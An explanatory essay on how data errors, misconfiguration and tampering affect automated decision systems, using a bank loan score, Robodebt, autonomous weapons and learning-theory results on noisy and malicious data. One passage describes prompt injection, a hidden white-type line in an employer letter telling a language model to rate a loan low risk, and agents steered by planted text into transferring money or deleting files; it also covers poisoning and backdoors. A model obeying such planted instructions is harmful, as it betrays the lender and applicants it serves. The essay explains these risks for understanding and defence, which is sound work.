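# Data errors, misconfiguration and tampering in AI systems that make decisions

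## How a delegated decision depends on its data

A delegated decision is a decision that a computer system makes, or prepares so fully that people usually follow it. Banks delegate decisions on loans, insurers on prices and public agencies on benefits. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a governance guide from the Gradient Institute, adds hiring, parole scores and traffic routing. In the guide, delegation means that people specify an objective and choose the data, and the system generates predictions, recommendations or actions from these. This is not delegation in the legal sense, since an algorithm cannot hold legal authority.

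Data-related failures in AI systems that make decisions have three causes. A data error is a record, label or measurement that is unintentionally wrong, missing or out of date. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, mapping, threshold or connection that makes a system misread or misuse data that may be correct. Tampering is the deliberate alteration of data to change what a system decides. A system can also do harm with perfect data, for instance if its designers gave it a bad objective.

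### A loan application, from record to outcome

Suppose a bank scores each loan application on about a hundred variables, such as income, rent, years in the current job, number of credit cards and missed payments. Engineers call these variables features.

Before the bank can score anyone, its developers collect the files of past borrowers. These files are the training data, the examples a model learns from before anyone uses it. Each file holds the borrower's features and a label that records how the loan ended. In the scheme that Caetano and colleagues describe, a learning algorithm finds which patterns of transactions go with repayment. It produces a second algorithm, the model, which uses a customer's history to estimate the probability that the customer will repay. The labels need as much scrutiny as the features, because somebody had to decide whether a borrower who paid four months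 late and then settled in full counts as a default. If two branches decided differently, the model learns from inconsistent labels.

The system also depends on reference tables and settings, which people write by hand and seldom look at again. One table converts postcodes into regions and another converts job titles into occupational groups. A mapping matches fields in the credit bureau's file to features in the model, and default values fill empty fields. The most important setting is the threshold, the score above or below which the system acts. The bank might approve everyone above 0.92, refuse everyone below 0.85 and send the rest to a loan officer.

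When an applicant fills in the form, the system reads her answers, payslip, credit bureau file and account history. These are the live inputs, the data about the case it is deciding. The model calculates a probability from them, and the system compares that probability with the threshold.

In newer systems, errors and tampering can also enter through retrieved documents and stored memory. If the bank uses a language model (a model trained on text to read and write text) to check the paperwork, the model may retrieve documents as it works, such as the bank's lending policy or a web page about the applicant's employer. It may also keep a stored memory, such as notes from an earlier conversation with the same customer. The documents and the memory affect the answer as much as the form does.

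Most of these data had a long history before they reached the bank. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the life of data into creation, collection, organisation and use. According to the primer, people make choices at every stage, including which data to collect and which to consider valuable. The primer is about military data, but the same stages fit the loan well. An employer creates the salary figure, a payroll firm collects it and a credit bureau organises it, all outside the bank's control, before the bank uses it.

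### Three causes behind one wrong number

The applicant earns 3,500 a month. The field for monthly income in her file reads 42,000, which is her salary for the year.

If a bank's records overstate a loan applicant's monthly income, the cause could be a data error, such as a branch employee copying the yearly figure from her payslip into the monthly field. It could also be a misconfiguration, in which the payroll firm sends correctly labelled yearly salaries but whoever set up the connection directed them into the monthly field. Every record the firm sends is then correct, but the bank overstates the income of every applicant whose employer uses that firm. Or somebody could have tampered with the file, changing the stored figure to get the loan approved.

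The model applies the same weights to the number 42,000 and returns the same probability, whether the number came from a typing slip, a wrong mapping or tampering. To find the cause, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as the original payslip, the history of the import settings and the log of who edited the file. This record of where data came from and who has changed them is called provenance. The pattern across many cases also helps, because typing slips tend to scatter across applicants, a wrong mapping affects everyone who comes in by the same route, and tampering is concentrated where somebody gains from it. But if the applicant forged the payslip before scanning it, the bank's log will show an ordinary upload.

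The causes can also be hard to tell apart. Kostopoulos defines data integrity as accuracy, completeness and consistency together with safety from outside manipulation, so the term covers both honest mistakes and sabotage. One of her examples of an attack is a change to the heat threshold at which a weapon responds. This is tampering because someone made the change on purpose, but an engineer who found the change would probably suspect misconfiguration first, because the threshold is a setting.

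Even if data errors, misconfiguration and tampering are indistinguishable in the model's input, intent matters because an attacker chooses the false value. A fraudster would be unlikely to enter a salary of 42,000, because a simple range check would catch it. He would enter the smallest plausible salary that lifts the score over the threshold, perhaps 4,600. Accidental mistakes in a hundred features push the score both up and down and partly cancel, while an attacker pushes it in one direction only. The fraudster also looks for a way around any check the bank adds, while typing errors continue as before.

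The rate at which a check catches accidental errors is poor evidence of how well it will work against someone who knows about the check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. In one case it cites, a single research team got past 13 existing defences with attacks adapted to them.

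Tampering is not always the most harmful of the three. A wrong mapping can affect every loan the bank makes until somebody notices, whereas a forged payslip affects only one.

### The kinds of system, and who can write to their data

Which of these failures a system is vulnerable to depends a good deal on what it uses as data and who can change that data.

The simplest decision system is a set of hand-written rules. For example, a credit manager decides that the bank will refuse anyone who has defaulted in the past three years, and a programmer turns that into code. The system has no training data to corrupt. Its data are the live records, the reference tables and the numbers in the rules. Bank staff can write to the rules and tables, and credit bureaus, employers and applicants can write to the records. Because people can read the rules, an auditor can in principle trace a wrong outcome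 to one line of code and one data field.

A statistical score on records, like the loan model above, replaces the manager's rules with weights that an algorithm learned from past cases, so an attacker can target those cases too. Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with stored data that a system will later retrieve. Evasion is tampering with a live input so that a trained model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues list research attacks of both kinds on data in tables, with poisoning used against healthcare and business models and evasion against financial ones. The people who can write to a score's data include everyone who could write to the rule system's records, and whoever labeled the past cases years ago.

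Accurate records can also produce a misleading score. NarxCare is a US system that tracks patients' use of potentially addictive drugs and alerts doctors to possible addiction. Caetano and colleagues cite a press report that a patient's risk score may change if she buys medicine for a chronically ill pet. The pharmacy recorded the purchase correctly, but the medicine was for the animal. Doctors could hardly correct for this, because the company behind NarxCare did not clearly disclose which features the model used.

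Image and sensor systems work on signals instead of records. Many use a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, which learns from labelled pictures, radar echoes or sound to recognise what is in front of a sensor. The labelled examples are its training data, and the sensor's current signal is its live input. Anyone who can change the scene can change that input without a password or an account. For example, someone could try to mislead the network by putting a sticker on a road sign. Weather can also change the input.

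Self-driving cars show how hard it is to identify the cause of an error. The Geneva-based security centre GCSP (2026) lists possible false detections first among its categories of self-driving crashes. In these crashes, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The cause of the false detections is unknown, though there is some evidence for shadows, and a low sun that washes out the sensor may contribute. In 50% of autonomous-vehicle crashes, another vehicle runs into the back of the car, compared with around 30% of crashes between human drivers. This difference is only suggestive of false detections, because a driver can also run into a car that braked for a good reason.

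Language models learn from text, much of it from the public internet. Their live input is also text, made up of the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and any documents the system retrieves. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems in applications built on these models to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the loan example, an applicant could add a line in white type to her employer's letter telling the reader to rate the application as low risk. A rule system or a statistical score that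 takes only the salary from that letter would be unaffected by the line, but a language model might act on it. Anyone who can publish a web page or send a document can therefore add to a language model's data and, to some extent, its instructions.

An agent is a language model that searches, runs programs or takes other actions by itself. The software around it calls the model, carries out the step the model selected, and adds the result to the next prompt. The agent's data include everything a language model reads, plus the output of every tool it uses and, in some designs, a memory that lasts from task to task. The agent can also write data that it later reads. If it misreads a customer's payslip and saves the wrong salary in a note, it will treat that note as fact when it reads it next month. A person who plants an instruction on a page the agent visits may also make it take an action,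 such as transferring money or deleting a file, whereas a plain language model would only have produced bad text.

Any of the learned kinds of system above can be built to keep learning in use, as when a bank retrains its model every month on recent loans. Live input later becomes training data, so an error that affected one applicant can affect later ones. Missed payments will eventually show the bank which applicants it wrongly approved, but it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid. In federated learning, many clients train one model together, each training on its own data and sending an update to a central server. Every participant can therefore change the shared model, and the server never receives the records behind the updates. Learning from data that outsiders supply has long been a concern. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against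 software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

### How NIST sorts attacks and UNIDIR sorts data problems

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The types are predictive systems, such as the loan score, and generative ones, such as language models. The stages are training and deployment. An attacker's goal may be to stop the system from working for its users (availability), to make it produce the output the attacker wants (integrity) or to extract information about the training data or the model (privacy). For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on the output. Access ranges from control of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the source code, through control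 of the live inputs, to only being able to send queries and read the answers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Under this scheme, a forged payslip is an integrity attack at deployment by someone who controls one live input and usually has black-box knowledge. An employee who changes the labels on defaulted loans to "repaid" is attacking at the training stage. A backdoor attack typically requires control of both training data and live inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. The taxonomy excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it does not cover most failures caused by data errors and misconfiguration.

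UNIDIR's work on weapons focuses on data and covers both accidental and deliberate problems. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data on which it was developed and tested. War makes all four conditions harder to meet. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's studies, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) list the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment data. Such discrepancies can occur even when every record is correct. In an example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a camera trained in desert glare may misread a headlight in fog, even though both work properly.

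The title *Known Unknowns* refers to failures that are certain to happen but impossible to specify beforehand. In the institute's press release (UNIDIR, 2021), Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He bases this on the nature of the systems and of battlefields, and he gives no failure rate. Popular Science explains the argument with several imagined cases, such as an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and at least one real case. In October 2020 a sensor company presented software that it said could tell military from civilian vehicles, but in the same video the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Such failures make responsibility hard to assign, as Spazian and colleagues explain. It may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for a technical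 fault that nobody could have anticipated. Yet because all such systems fail at some point, one could also argue that their users should have anticipated some kind of harm.

### What delegation removes

In a bank without automated decisions, the board sets policy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers, using discretion where the rules don't cover a case. According to Caetano and colleagues, when an AI system takes over the front line, the staff give way to developers, who encode the objective, and machines, which generate and execute the detailed rules. The developers often know little about lending and never meet a borrower, and the machines apply whatever they have. This removes all discretion towards the customer, along with the common sense that front-line staff routinely use as a control.

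A loan officer who reads that a shop assistant earns 42,000 a month will suspect an error and phone to check. No rule tells her to do this, and the bank may never have listed her suspicion among its safeguards, so it may not notice the loss when it automates her job. An automated system has only the file to go on. Caetano and colleagues write that such systems "don't see a person but a datapoint". The system will query the figure only if somebody thought of the check in advance.

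The Australian government's automated recovery of welfare overpayments became known as Robodebt. Before 2015, officials reviewed some of the discrepancies between tax and welfare records and gathered more material before concluding that a person owed money. Under the new system, a mismatch triggered a letter, and if the recipient did not reply, the system raised a debt. The matching treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly over the year, which is often wrong for people with irregular work. A debt could therefore be false even when the tax records were entirely correct, which makes this a case of misconfiguration on a national scale. The new system also removed the review in which an official could have asked when the person had actually worked.

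The clerk whom the system replaced was an imperfect safeguard. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions often show significant bias and noise, and that an organisation which never measures them may have little idea how good they are. A tired clerk with sixty files on her desk may let the 42,000 through. She is also much better placed to catch an absurd entry than a plausible one, so without her the bank probably loses more protection against typing slips than against a careful forger, whose 4,600 would have looked fine to her too.

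Many organisations therefore have a person approve what the system proposes. This restores some of the clerk's function, but less than one might hope, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. The reviewer may also lack the information or time to challenge the system. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data or deliberate deception, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on that rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check.

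## What mathematics says about random errors and deliberate tampering

Simple arithmetic shows that when a model adds up many variables, an attacker can move a loan score further than accidental errors of the same size. For training data, the results depend heavily on whether chance or an attacker determines which records are corrupted.

### Errors in one applicant's file

Suppose the bank's model multiplies each of 100 features by a weight and adds up the results:

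score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Every weight is either 0.1, like the one on years in the current job, or −0.1, like the one on missed payments. The developers have rescaled each feature so that one unit equals its typical spread among applicants. If every value in a file is off by 0.1, each error moves the score up or down by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel. Their variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and the standard deviation of the total error is the square root of that, 0.1. About seven applicants in ten end up within 0.1 of their correct score.

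An attacker who knows the weights raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score moves by 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. Random errors could do the same, but the chance that a hundred of them all match that pattern is about 1 in 10³⁰.

A misconfiguration might instead raise every value by 0.1, for instance because the software subtracts an outdated average from each feature. The effect depends on the signs of the weights. With 50 positive and 50 negative weights, the shift is zero. With 60 and 40, it is 0.2. If all the weights have the same sign, it is 1.0, as large as the shift the attack causes.

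In general, let each of n values be off by an amount a:

| Kind of error | Shift in the score | 100 variables | 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors (one standard deviation) | a × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Same shift in every value | a × the sum of the weights, ignoring the sign of the total | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 100 |
| Attacker who picks every direction | a × the sum of the weights' sizes | 1.0 | 100 |

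When all weights are equal in size, the attacker's shift is √n times the typical random shift. The gap is smaller when the weights are unequal and almost disappears if one variable dominates the score.

The effect of a shift of 1.0 depends on the scale. In logistic regression, a common method for credit scores, the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the customer repays. The bank refuses applicants whose probability of repaying is below 0.85, so an applicant whose true probability is 0.84 should be refused. A typical random error puts her between 0.83 and 0.85, so at best she goes to a loan officer. The full attack raises her to 0.93, and the bank approves her automatically. Applicants close to the line need a much smaller shift. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* gives the example of a slight change to the ratio of debt to total credit.

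Random errors also average out across applicants. If the bank scores 10,000 people with independent errors, the average error is about 0.001. A misconfiguration that adds 0.2 to every score does not average out, so the bank's whole loan book becomes riskier than its managers believe. Real errors are often partly correlated, because one careless clerk or faulty import affects several fields. If all the weights are positive and the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the standard deviation of the error in a single score rises from 0.1 to 0.33.

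Other proofs give the same square root when they measure a change by its total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of value by value. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), random noise must be roughly √n times as long as an attacker's change to flip a linear decision with n variables. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) adds an attacker who can only combine m randomly drawn directions and therefore needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as one chosen freely. With 10,000 variables and 100 such directions, this attacker's change must be about 10 times as long, and random noise about 100 times as long.

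### What the attacker can reach

Few people can alter all hundred fields of a loan file. An applicant who can change only five, by 0.1 each, moves the score by 0.05, which is half the typical random error. An attacker who can change all hundred but has to guess the signs of the weights, and gets 60% of them right, moves the score by 0.2 on average, because the 40 wrong guesses cancel 40 of the right ones.

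The limit on the size of each change matters as much as the number of fields. Changing a single variable with a weight of 0.1 by ten units moves the score by 1.0. If one unit is the typical spread of monthly incomes, say 1,500, then entering 42,000 instead of 3,500 is an error of almost 26 units and adds about 2.6 to the score, far more than the attack on all hundred variables. A forged income of 4,600 adds 0.07, which helps only an applicant already near the threshold.

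The bank can restore a limit on each field's effect by capping each feature, say at three units from the average. One field can then shift the score by at most 0.6, however absurd the entry. The cap does not protect against many small changes that each stay well inside the permitted range.

### Mean and median

If values in the training data have no upper limit, changing just one of them can also raise the mean to any level. Suppose the bank fills empty income fields with the mean income from 101 past files, which is 3,000. If someone replaces one income of 3,000 with 42,000, the mean rises to about 3,386. Replacing it with 710,000 raises the mean to 10,000.

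The median, the middle value when the incomes are sorted, hardly changes. An attacker who controls 50 of the 101 files can move it at most to the lowest or highest honest income. With 51 files, he can set it to any value. A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move it without limit. This share is 1/n for the mean of n values and about half for the median.

Tampering can still move the median below the breakdown point. If honest incomes follow a bell curve and an attacker's invented high earners make up the top 10% of the file, the median rises by about 0.14 standard deviations. Without tampering, the median's variance on bell-curve data is about 57% higher than the mean's in large samples, so the bank would need about 57% more files for the same precision.

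### Labels that go wrong at random

A model that learns from labelled examples can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage she has searched. She sometimes misses contraband, or arrests an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in his bag. In their model, every example is genuine, but each label is flipped with a fixed probability r, independently of the others.

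Their method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule's true error is d. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label is right, or because the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected share of disagreements is therefore

d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r)

When 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23%, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels at any flip rate below one half. The flips narrow the gap between the rules, here from 5 percentage points to 3, so the bank needs more examples to detect it.

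Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the number of examples that is enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1 − 2r)²)

Here N is the number of candidate rules, e is the largest error the bank will accept and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. For a million candidates, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, it gives about 14,000 examples when r is close to zero, 39,000 at 20% flips and 350,000 at 40%. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)², so 20% flips multiply it by 2.8 and 40% flips by 25. When r is one half, the labels are completely random and no amount of data helps.

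If the bank knew that every label was correct, about 340 examples would be enough, because it could discard a rule the first time the rule disagreed with a label. Part of the jump from 340 to 14,000 comes from a loose proof. Angluin and Laird mention a sharper bound by Laird that grows with 1/e instead of 1/e². *Noise in Classification* (2020) likewise finds that the number of examples needed grows with about 1/e for random flips, but with about 1/e² when the labels may be wrong in any pattern.

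The bank does not need to know the flip rate r. The correct rule disagrees with a share r of the labels and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest disagreement rate among all rules is an estimate of r. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is harder. Angluin and Laird proved that even for very simple rules, this search belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. They also gave a different kind of fast method for one important family of rules.

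The errors also have to be spread evenly enough. Angluin and Laird show this with a counterexample about abstract sets, which can be restated with two bank branches. Suppose all the borrowers in the file repaid. Branch A has a tenth of them and mistakenly recorded 60% of its own as defaults. Branch B has the rest and mistakenly recorded 48% as defaults. The correct rule, that everyone repays, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate and still below one half. The wrong rule, that customers of branch A default, disagrees with only 47.2%, because most of branch A's labels are wrong. With more data, the bank becomes more certain of the wrong rule. Error rates can differ between branches without this effect as long as each is below one half, a condition that Diochnos discusses as Massart noise.

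A misconfiguration can easily violate that condition. If one branch's software swaps the codes for "repaid" and "defaulted", the overall error rate may be tiny, but nearly all of that branch's labels are wrong.

### Labels and records that someone chooses

Diochnos shows that deliberate label flips make learning no harder than random flips do if a coin toss decides which labels the saboteur may touch. The saboteur can choose which of these labels to flip, but he does the most damage by flipping them all, which is what the random process does anyway.

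Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied an attacker who replaces a random share t of the examples with anything he likes, choosing both the cases and their labels. He knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and he has unlimited computing power. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below e once t reaches e/(1 + e). For a target error of 5%, that threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

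Their proof uses two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan records, and 5% of borrowers are seasonal workers with identical applications. Under one rule they repay, under the other they default, and the two rules agree on everybody else. An attacker controls 476 of the records. The other 9,524 are correctly labelled, and 5% of them, also 476, are seasonal workers. The attacker turns all his records into seasonal workers with the opposite label. The data now contain 476 seasonal workers who repaid and 476 who defaulted, and would look the same if the other rule were true. Whichever rule the bank picks, it may be wrong about 5% of its applicants. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. An attacker who controls more than 4.8% of the records can do the same and leave the rest of his records unaltered.

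A smaller amount of tampering does limited damage. Kearns and Li showed that if the fraction of false records, t, is less than a quarter of the target error rate, a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible records meets the target, given enough examples. For a 5% target, this allows 1.25% of the records to be false. The best achievable error for fixed rules is about t/(1 − t), so tampering with 1% of the records lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

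In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) halved that figure by letting the rule answer at random. If the bank tosses a coin for each seasonal worker, it is wrong about half of them, or 2.5% of all applicants instead of 5%. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also held for randomized rules, but their limit does not. Such rules can still meet a 5% error target until the tampered share approaches 9.1%, in line with the limit of 2e/(1 + 2e) in *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*. Earlier methods needed enormous samples to reach this limit, but Blanc's needs a reasonable number of examples.

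Few banks would want to decide loans by coin toss, but Blanc also shows that fixed rules can do almost as well as random ones if no single profile makes up a large part of the data. The tie in the example arises only because hundreds of seasonal workers have identical files.

An insider who can read the whole file before choosing his targets is more dangerous. Suppose seasonal workers make up 1,000 of the 10,000 records and all of them repaid. If he changes 500 of their labels to "defaulted", he alters 5% of the labels in the file, and the bank again faces a tie, this time over 10% of its applicants. Random flips at a rate of 20% would have changed only about 200 of the 1,000, leaving a clear majority correct. Blanc puts the best error that fixed rules can guarantee against such an insider at 2t, where t is the share he alters.

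*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this insider with the attacker who gets random records, when the learning algorithm must run in a reasonable time. The two attackers are essentially equivalent if the algorithm has to work for every possible population of cases, but the insider can do far more damage if the algorithm may specialise in one known population. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, an efficient algorithm can learn some problems well despite the attacker who gets random records, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them against an insider who alters a much smaller share of the records.

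### Whether more variables make neural networks easier to fool

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the square-root gap for a linear model would be about 388. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a model give the wrong answer. They argued that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if it takes enough input values, because the combined effect of the changes grows in proportion to the number of values, while the largest change to any one value stays the same. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to the complicated, non-linear shape of neural networks.

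They tested the idea on deep networks by shifting every pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the network's error, much as the loan attacker moves each feature according to the sign of its weight. These small shifts changed the networks' answers. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

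Honest scores also spread out as variables are added, which the arithmetic does not take into account. In the loan model with independent features, honest scores have a spread of 1.0 with 100 variables and 10 with 10,000. The attack moves the score by 1.0 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so it becomes ten times as strong relative to the spread. But if the new variables are near-copies of the old ones, like neighbouring pixels in a sharper version of the same photograph, the spread grows as fast as the attack's effect, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra variables.

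Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. Taken literally, the explanation implies that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The experiments found them on different pieces, and the path between them crossed many more joins than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. That is fair if the assumption is taken literally, but the network's output can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many joins, so small changes may still add up. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support the linear explanation, but acknowledges the objection that linear models do not always have adversarial examples.

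A rival explanation is that networks learn to rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. In the loan model, such a pattern might be a weak link between repayment and the hour at which people apply. It could improve predictions for honest applicants, but anyone who knew about it could exploit it just by choosing when to apply. The main evidence, as *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* summarises it, is that researchers can train a working classifier on adversarial examples alone, which would be hard to explain if the changes were meaningless noise.

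The two explanations are compatible. The linear one describes how small changes add up, and the other explains why a network gives weight to so many fragile signals. If both are right, extra variables make a model easier to fool when they bring new fragile patterns, and their number matters less. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls a large number of inputs a potential cause of adversarial examples. It also shows that a linear model can have them simply because its weights point in a different direction from those of the true rule.

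### People who change their own data

Loan applicants want to be approved, not to do as much damage as possible, and they stop making changes once they are over the threshold. Hardt and colleagues (2016) modelled this as a game called strategic classification. The bank first chooses a rule. Applicants learn the rule and change their features if the benefit outweighs the money and effort required, so the bank tries to choose a rule that still works after these changes.

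Suppose the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 2.0. The loan is worth 500 to an applicant, and raising her score by one unit costs her 1,000 in fees and trouble. She will pay for an increase of up to 0.5, so the bank now also approves everyone whose original score was between 1.5 and 2.0.

The bank can respond by raising the threshold to 2.5. If everyone behaves as the model predicts, it approves the same people as it would if nobody manipulated their score. But applicants with honest scores between 2.0 and 2.5, who deserved the loan, have to pay up to 500 to get it. Someone with an honest score of 2.2 who does not know how to raise it, or refuses to, loses the loan.

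A better response may be to give less weight to features that applicants can easily change. This makes the score less accurate for honest applicants, since those features can still carry real information. Hardt and colleagues found that the bank can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule for one family of cost functions, which describe how hard it is to change each feature. However, the bank must know roughly how hard each change is, and this varies between applicants. A wealthy applicant can move money between accounts for a month more easily than a poor one.

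None of this requires a false record. An applicant who opens a second account only to improve her score has told the truth about her accounts. Gaming the score can also make her a better borrower. If she pays off a credit card to reach the threshold, her risk falls, and the bank should want its rule to encourage that. But the bank cannot tell from the score alone whether she used her own money or borrowed it from a friend for a week. Finding out how often people game real scores requires measurement.

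### What worst-case theorems cannot show about practice

Kearns and Li's theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that a bank with 5% tampered records will get 5% of its decisions wrong. The proof assumes a group of applicants of exactly the right size, an attacker who knows how to exploit it and a bank with no other information about that group. Diochnos says a weakness of this kind of theory is that a proof may rely on an artificial population not found in practice. A real attacker may not know which borrowers are hardest for the model to classify, so much of the tampering may have no effect.

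The positive results depend just as much on their assumptions. The formula for random flips assumes that the errors are independent, that a correct rule is among the candidates and that future applicants resemble past ones. Banks can rarely confirm any of these. Modern neural networks are also not trained by searching for the rule with the fewest disagreements, and Diochnos's survey does not cover methods for training them on noisy labels. Only experiments can show how well the results apply in practice.

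An error rate also doesn't show whom the errors affect. In the example with the seasonal workers, a bank with a 5% error rate may misjudge every one of them and nobody else. The bank might consider 95% accuracy a success and never look at that group separately.

The theorems assume the tampered share is known, but a bank usually has no way to measure it. If the errors are random flips, the bank can estimate their rate from the file by finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. But with 476 seasonal workers on each side, the bank cannot tell from the file which half is false, and would have to check the original payment records of a few dozen of them.

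## Experiments with ordinary errors in the data

To measure how much ordinary errors harm a model, researchers usually take a dataset they believe is correct, corrupt a known share of it, and compare the model's results before and after. They can corrupt the training data and retrain the model, corrupt the live inputs and leave the model unchanged, or do both. Because they add the errors themselves, they know which values are wrong.

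### Errors in tables of records

Budach, Mohammed and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment on 15 algorithms and nine datasets in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data*. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025) later published a version with 19 algorithms under the same title. One dataset holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, each with 20 features and a label for whether the customer kept to the contract. Others cover the customers of a fictional phone company, house prices and used cars. The researchers raised the level of most types of error in steps of a tenth and ran each setting five times with different random choices.

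Five of the algorithms were classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "repaid" and "defaulted". Two of them, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, add up weighted features, as the bank's score does. The others were a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions learned from data), a method that looks up the most similar past cases, and a small neural network. The researchers graded them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls as missed cases or false alarms increase.

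| Error | Only in the training data | Only in the live inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Little loss below 40% missing | Fast loss, in the end worse than always giving the commonest answer |
| Inaccurate features | Often little loss at first, then a steep fall | Steady loss, about 10% for linear models when the study's accuracy measure drops to 0.5 |
| Wrong labels | At most 10% loss for most algorithms with up to 20% wrong | Live inputs have no labels |
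| Same category written in several ways | Little loss | Slight, slow loss |
| Exact duplicates | Little loss, except in the small loan file | Little loss |

Missing values did more damage in live inputs than in training data, partly because of how the researchers filled the gaps. They put a fixed placeholder outside the feature's normal range in each empty field, such as −1 for income. A model trained on files with gaps could learn that the placeholder marked a missing value, but a model trained on complete files multiplied −1 by the usual weight as if it were a real income. When live inputs had gaps, models therefore tended to do better if their training data had gaps too.

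A bank can create the same mismatch through its settings, for instance if its developers fill empty income fields with the average while the live system fills them with zero. Nevin et al. (2025) tested such differences on more than 6,000 models that predict a number in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*. The mismatches meaningfully affected performance, sometimes improving it, and could change which model a developer would choose. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that the two cleaning steps match.

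The type of model that degraded first varied from test to test. On the loan file, the neural network lost more than 10% of its F1 after a small amount of noise was added to the training features, and it was already worse with 5% duplicates. That file is small, so a few repeated loans have a lot of influence, and the result may not carry over to a bank with a million loans. With wrong labels, the results of the neural network and the support vector machine varied most from run to run. On the phone company's data, inaccurate training features barely affected the two linear models up to a point, after which their performance fell quickly to the level of a model that always gives the most common answer.

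The ranking changed again when the models predicted a number, such as the price of a house. Missing values in live inputs hurt linear models most. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the most robust in most cases and usually much steadier than a single tree. But when Budach and colleagues added noise to the prices in the used-car training data, the forest got much worse, while the linear models' performance barely changed. The noise was as likely to raise a price as to lower it, so with thousands of cars and only eight features, it barely moved the fitted line. On the house data, with 79 features and only 1,460 houses, plain linear regression did far worse when features were inaccurate, but ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, did not.

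The amount of noise also affects how to interpret these results. The researchers added noise to the numerical features in every record, in proportion to each feature's average. At their lowest setting, monthly incomes averaging 3,000 would have received errors with a standard deviation of about 950. Such errors are much more widespread than the occasional typing slips in a bank's files, but few are as large as the error from entering a yearly salary in the monthly field.

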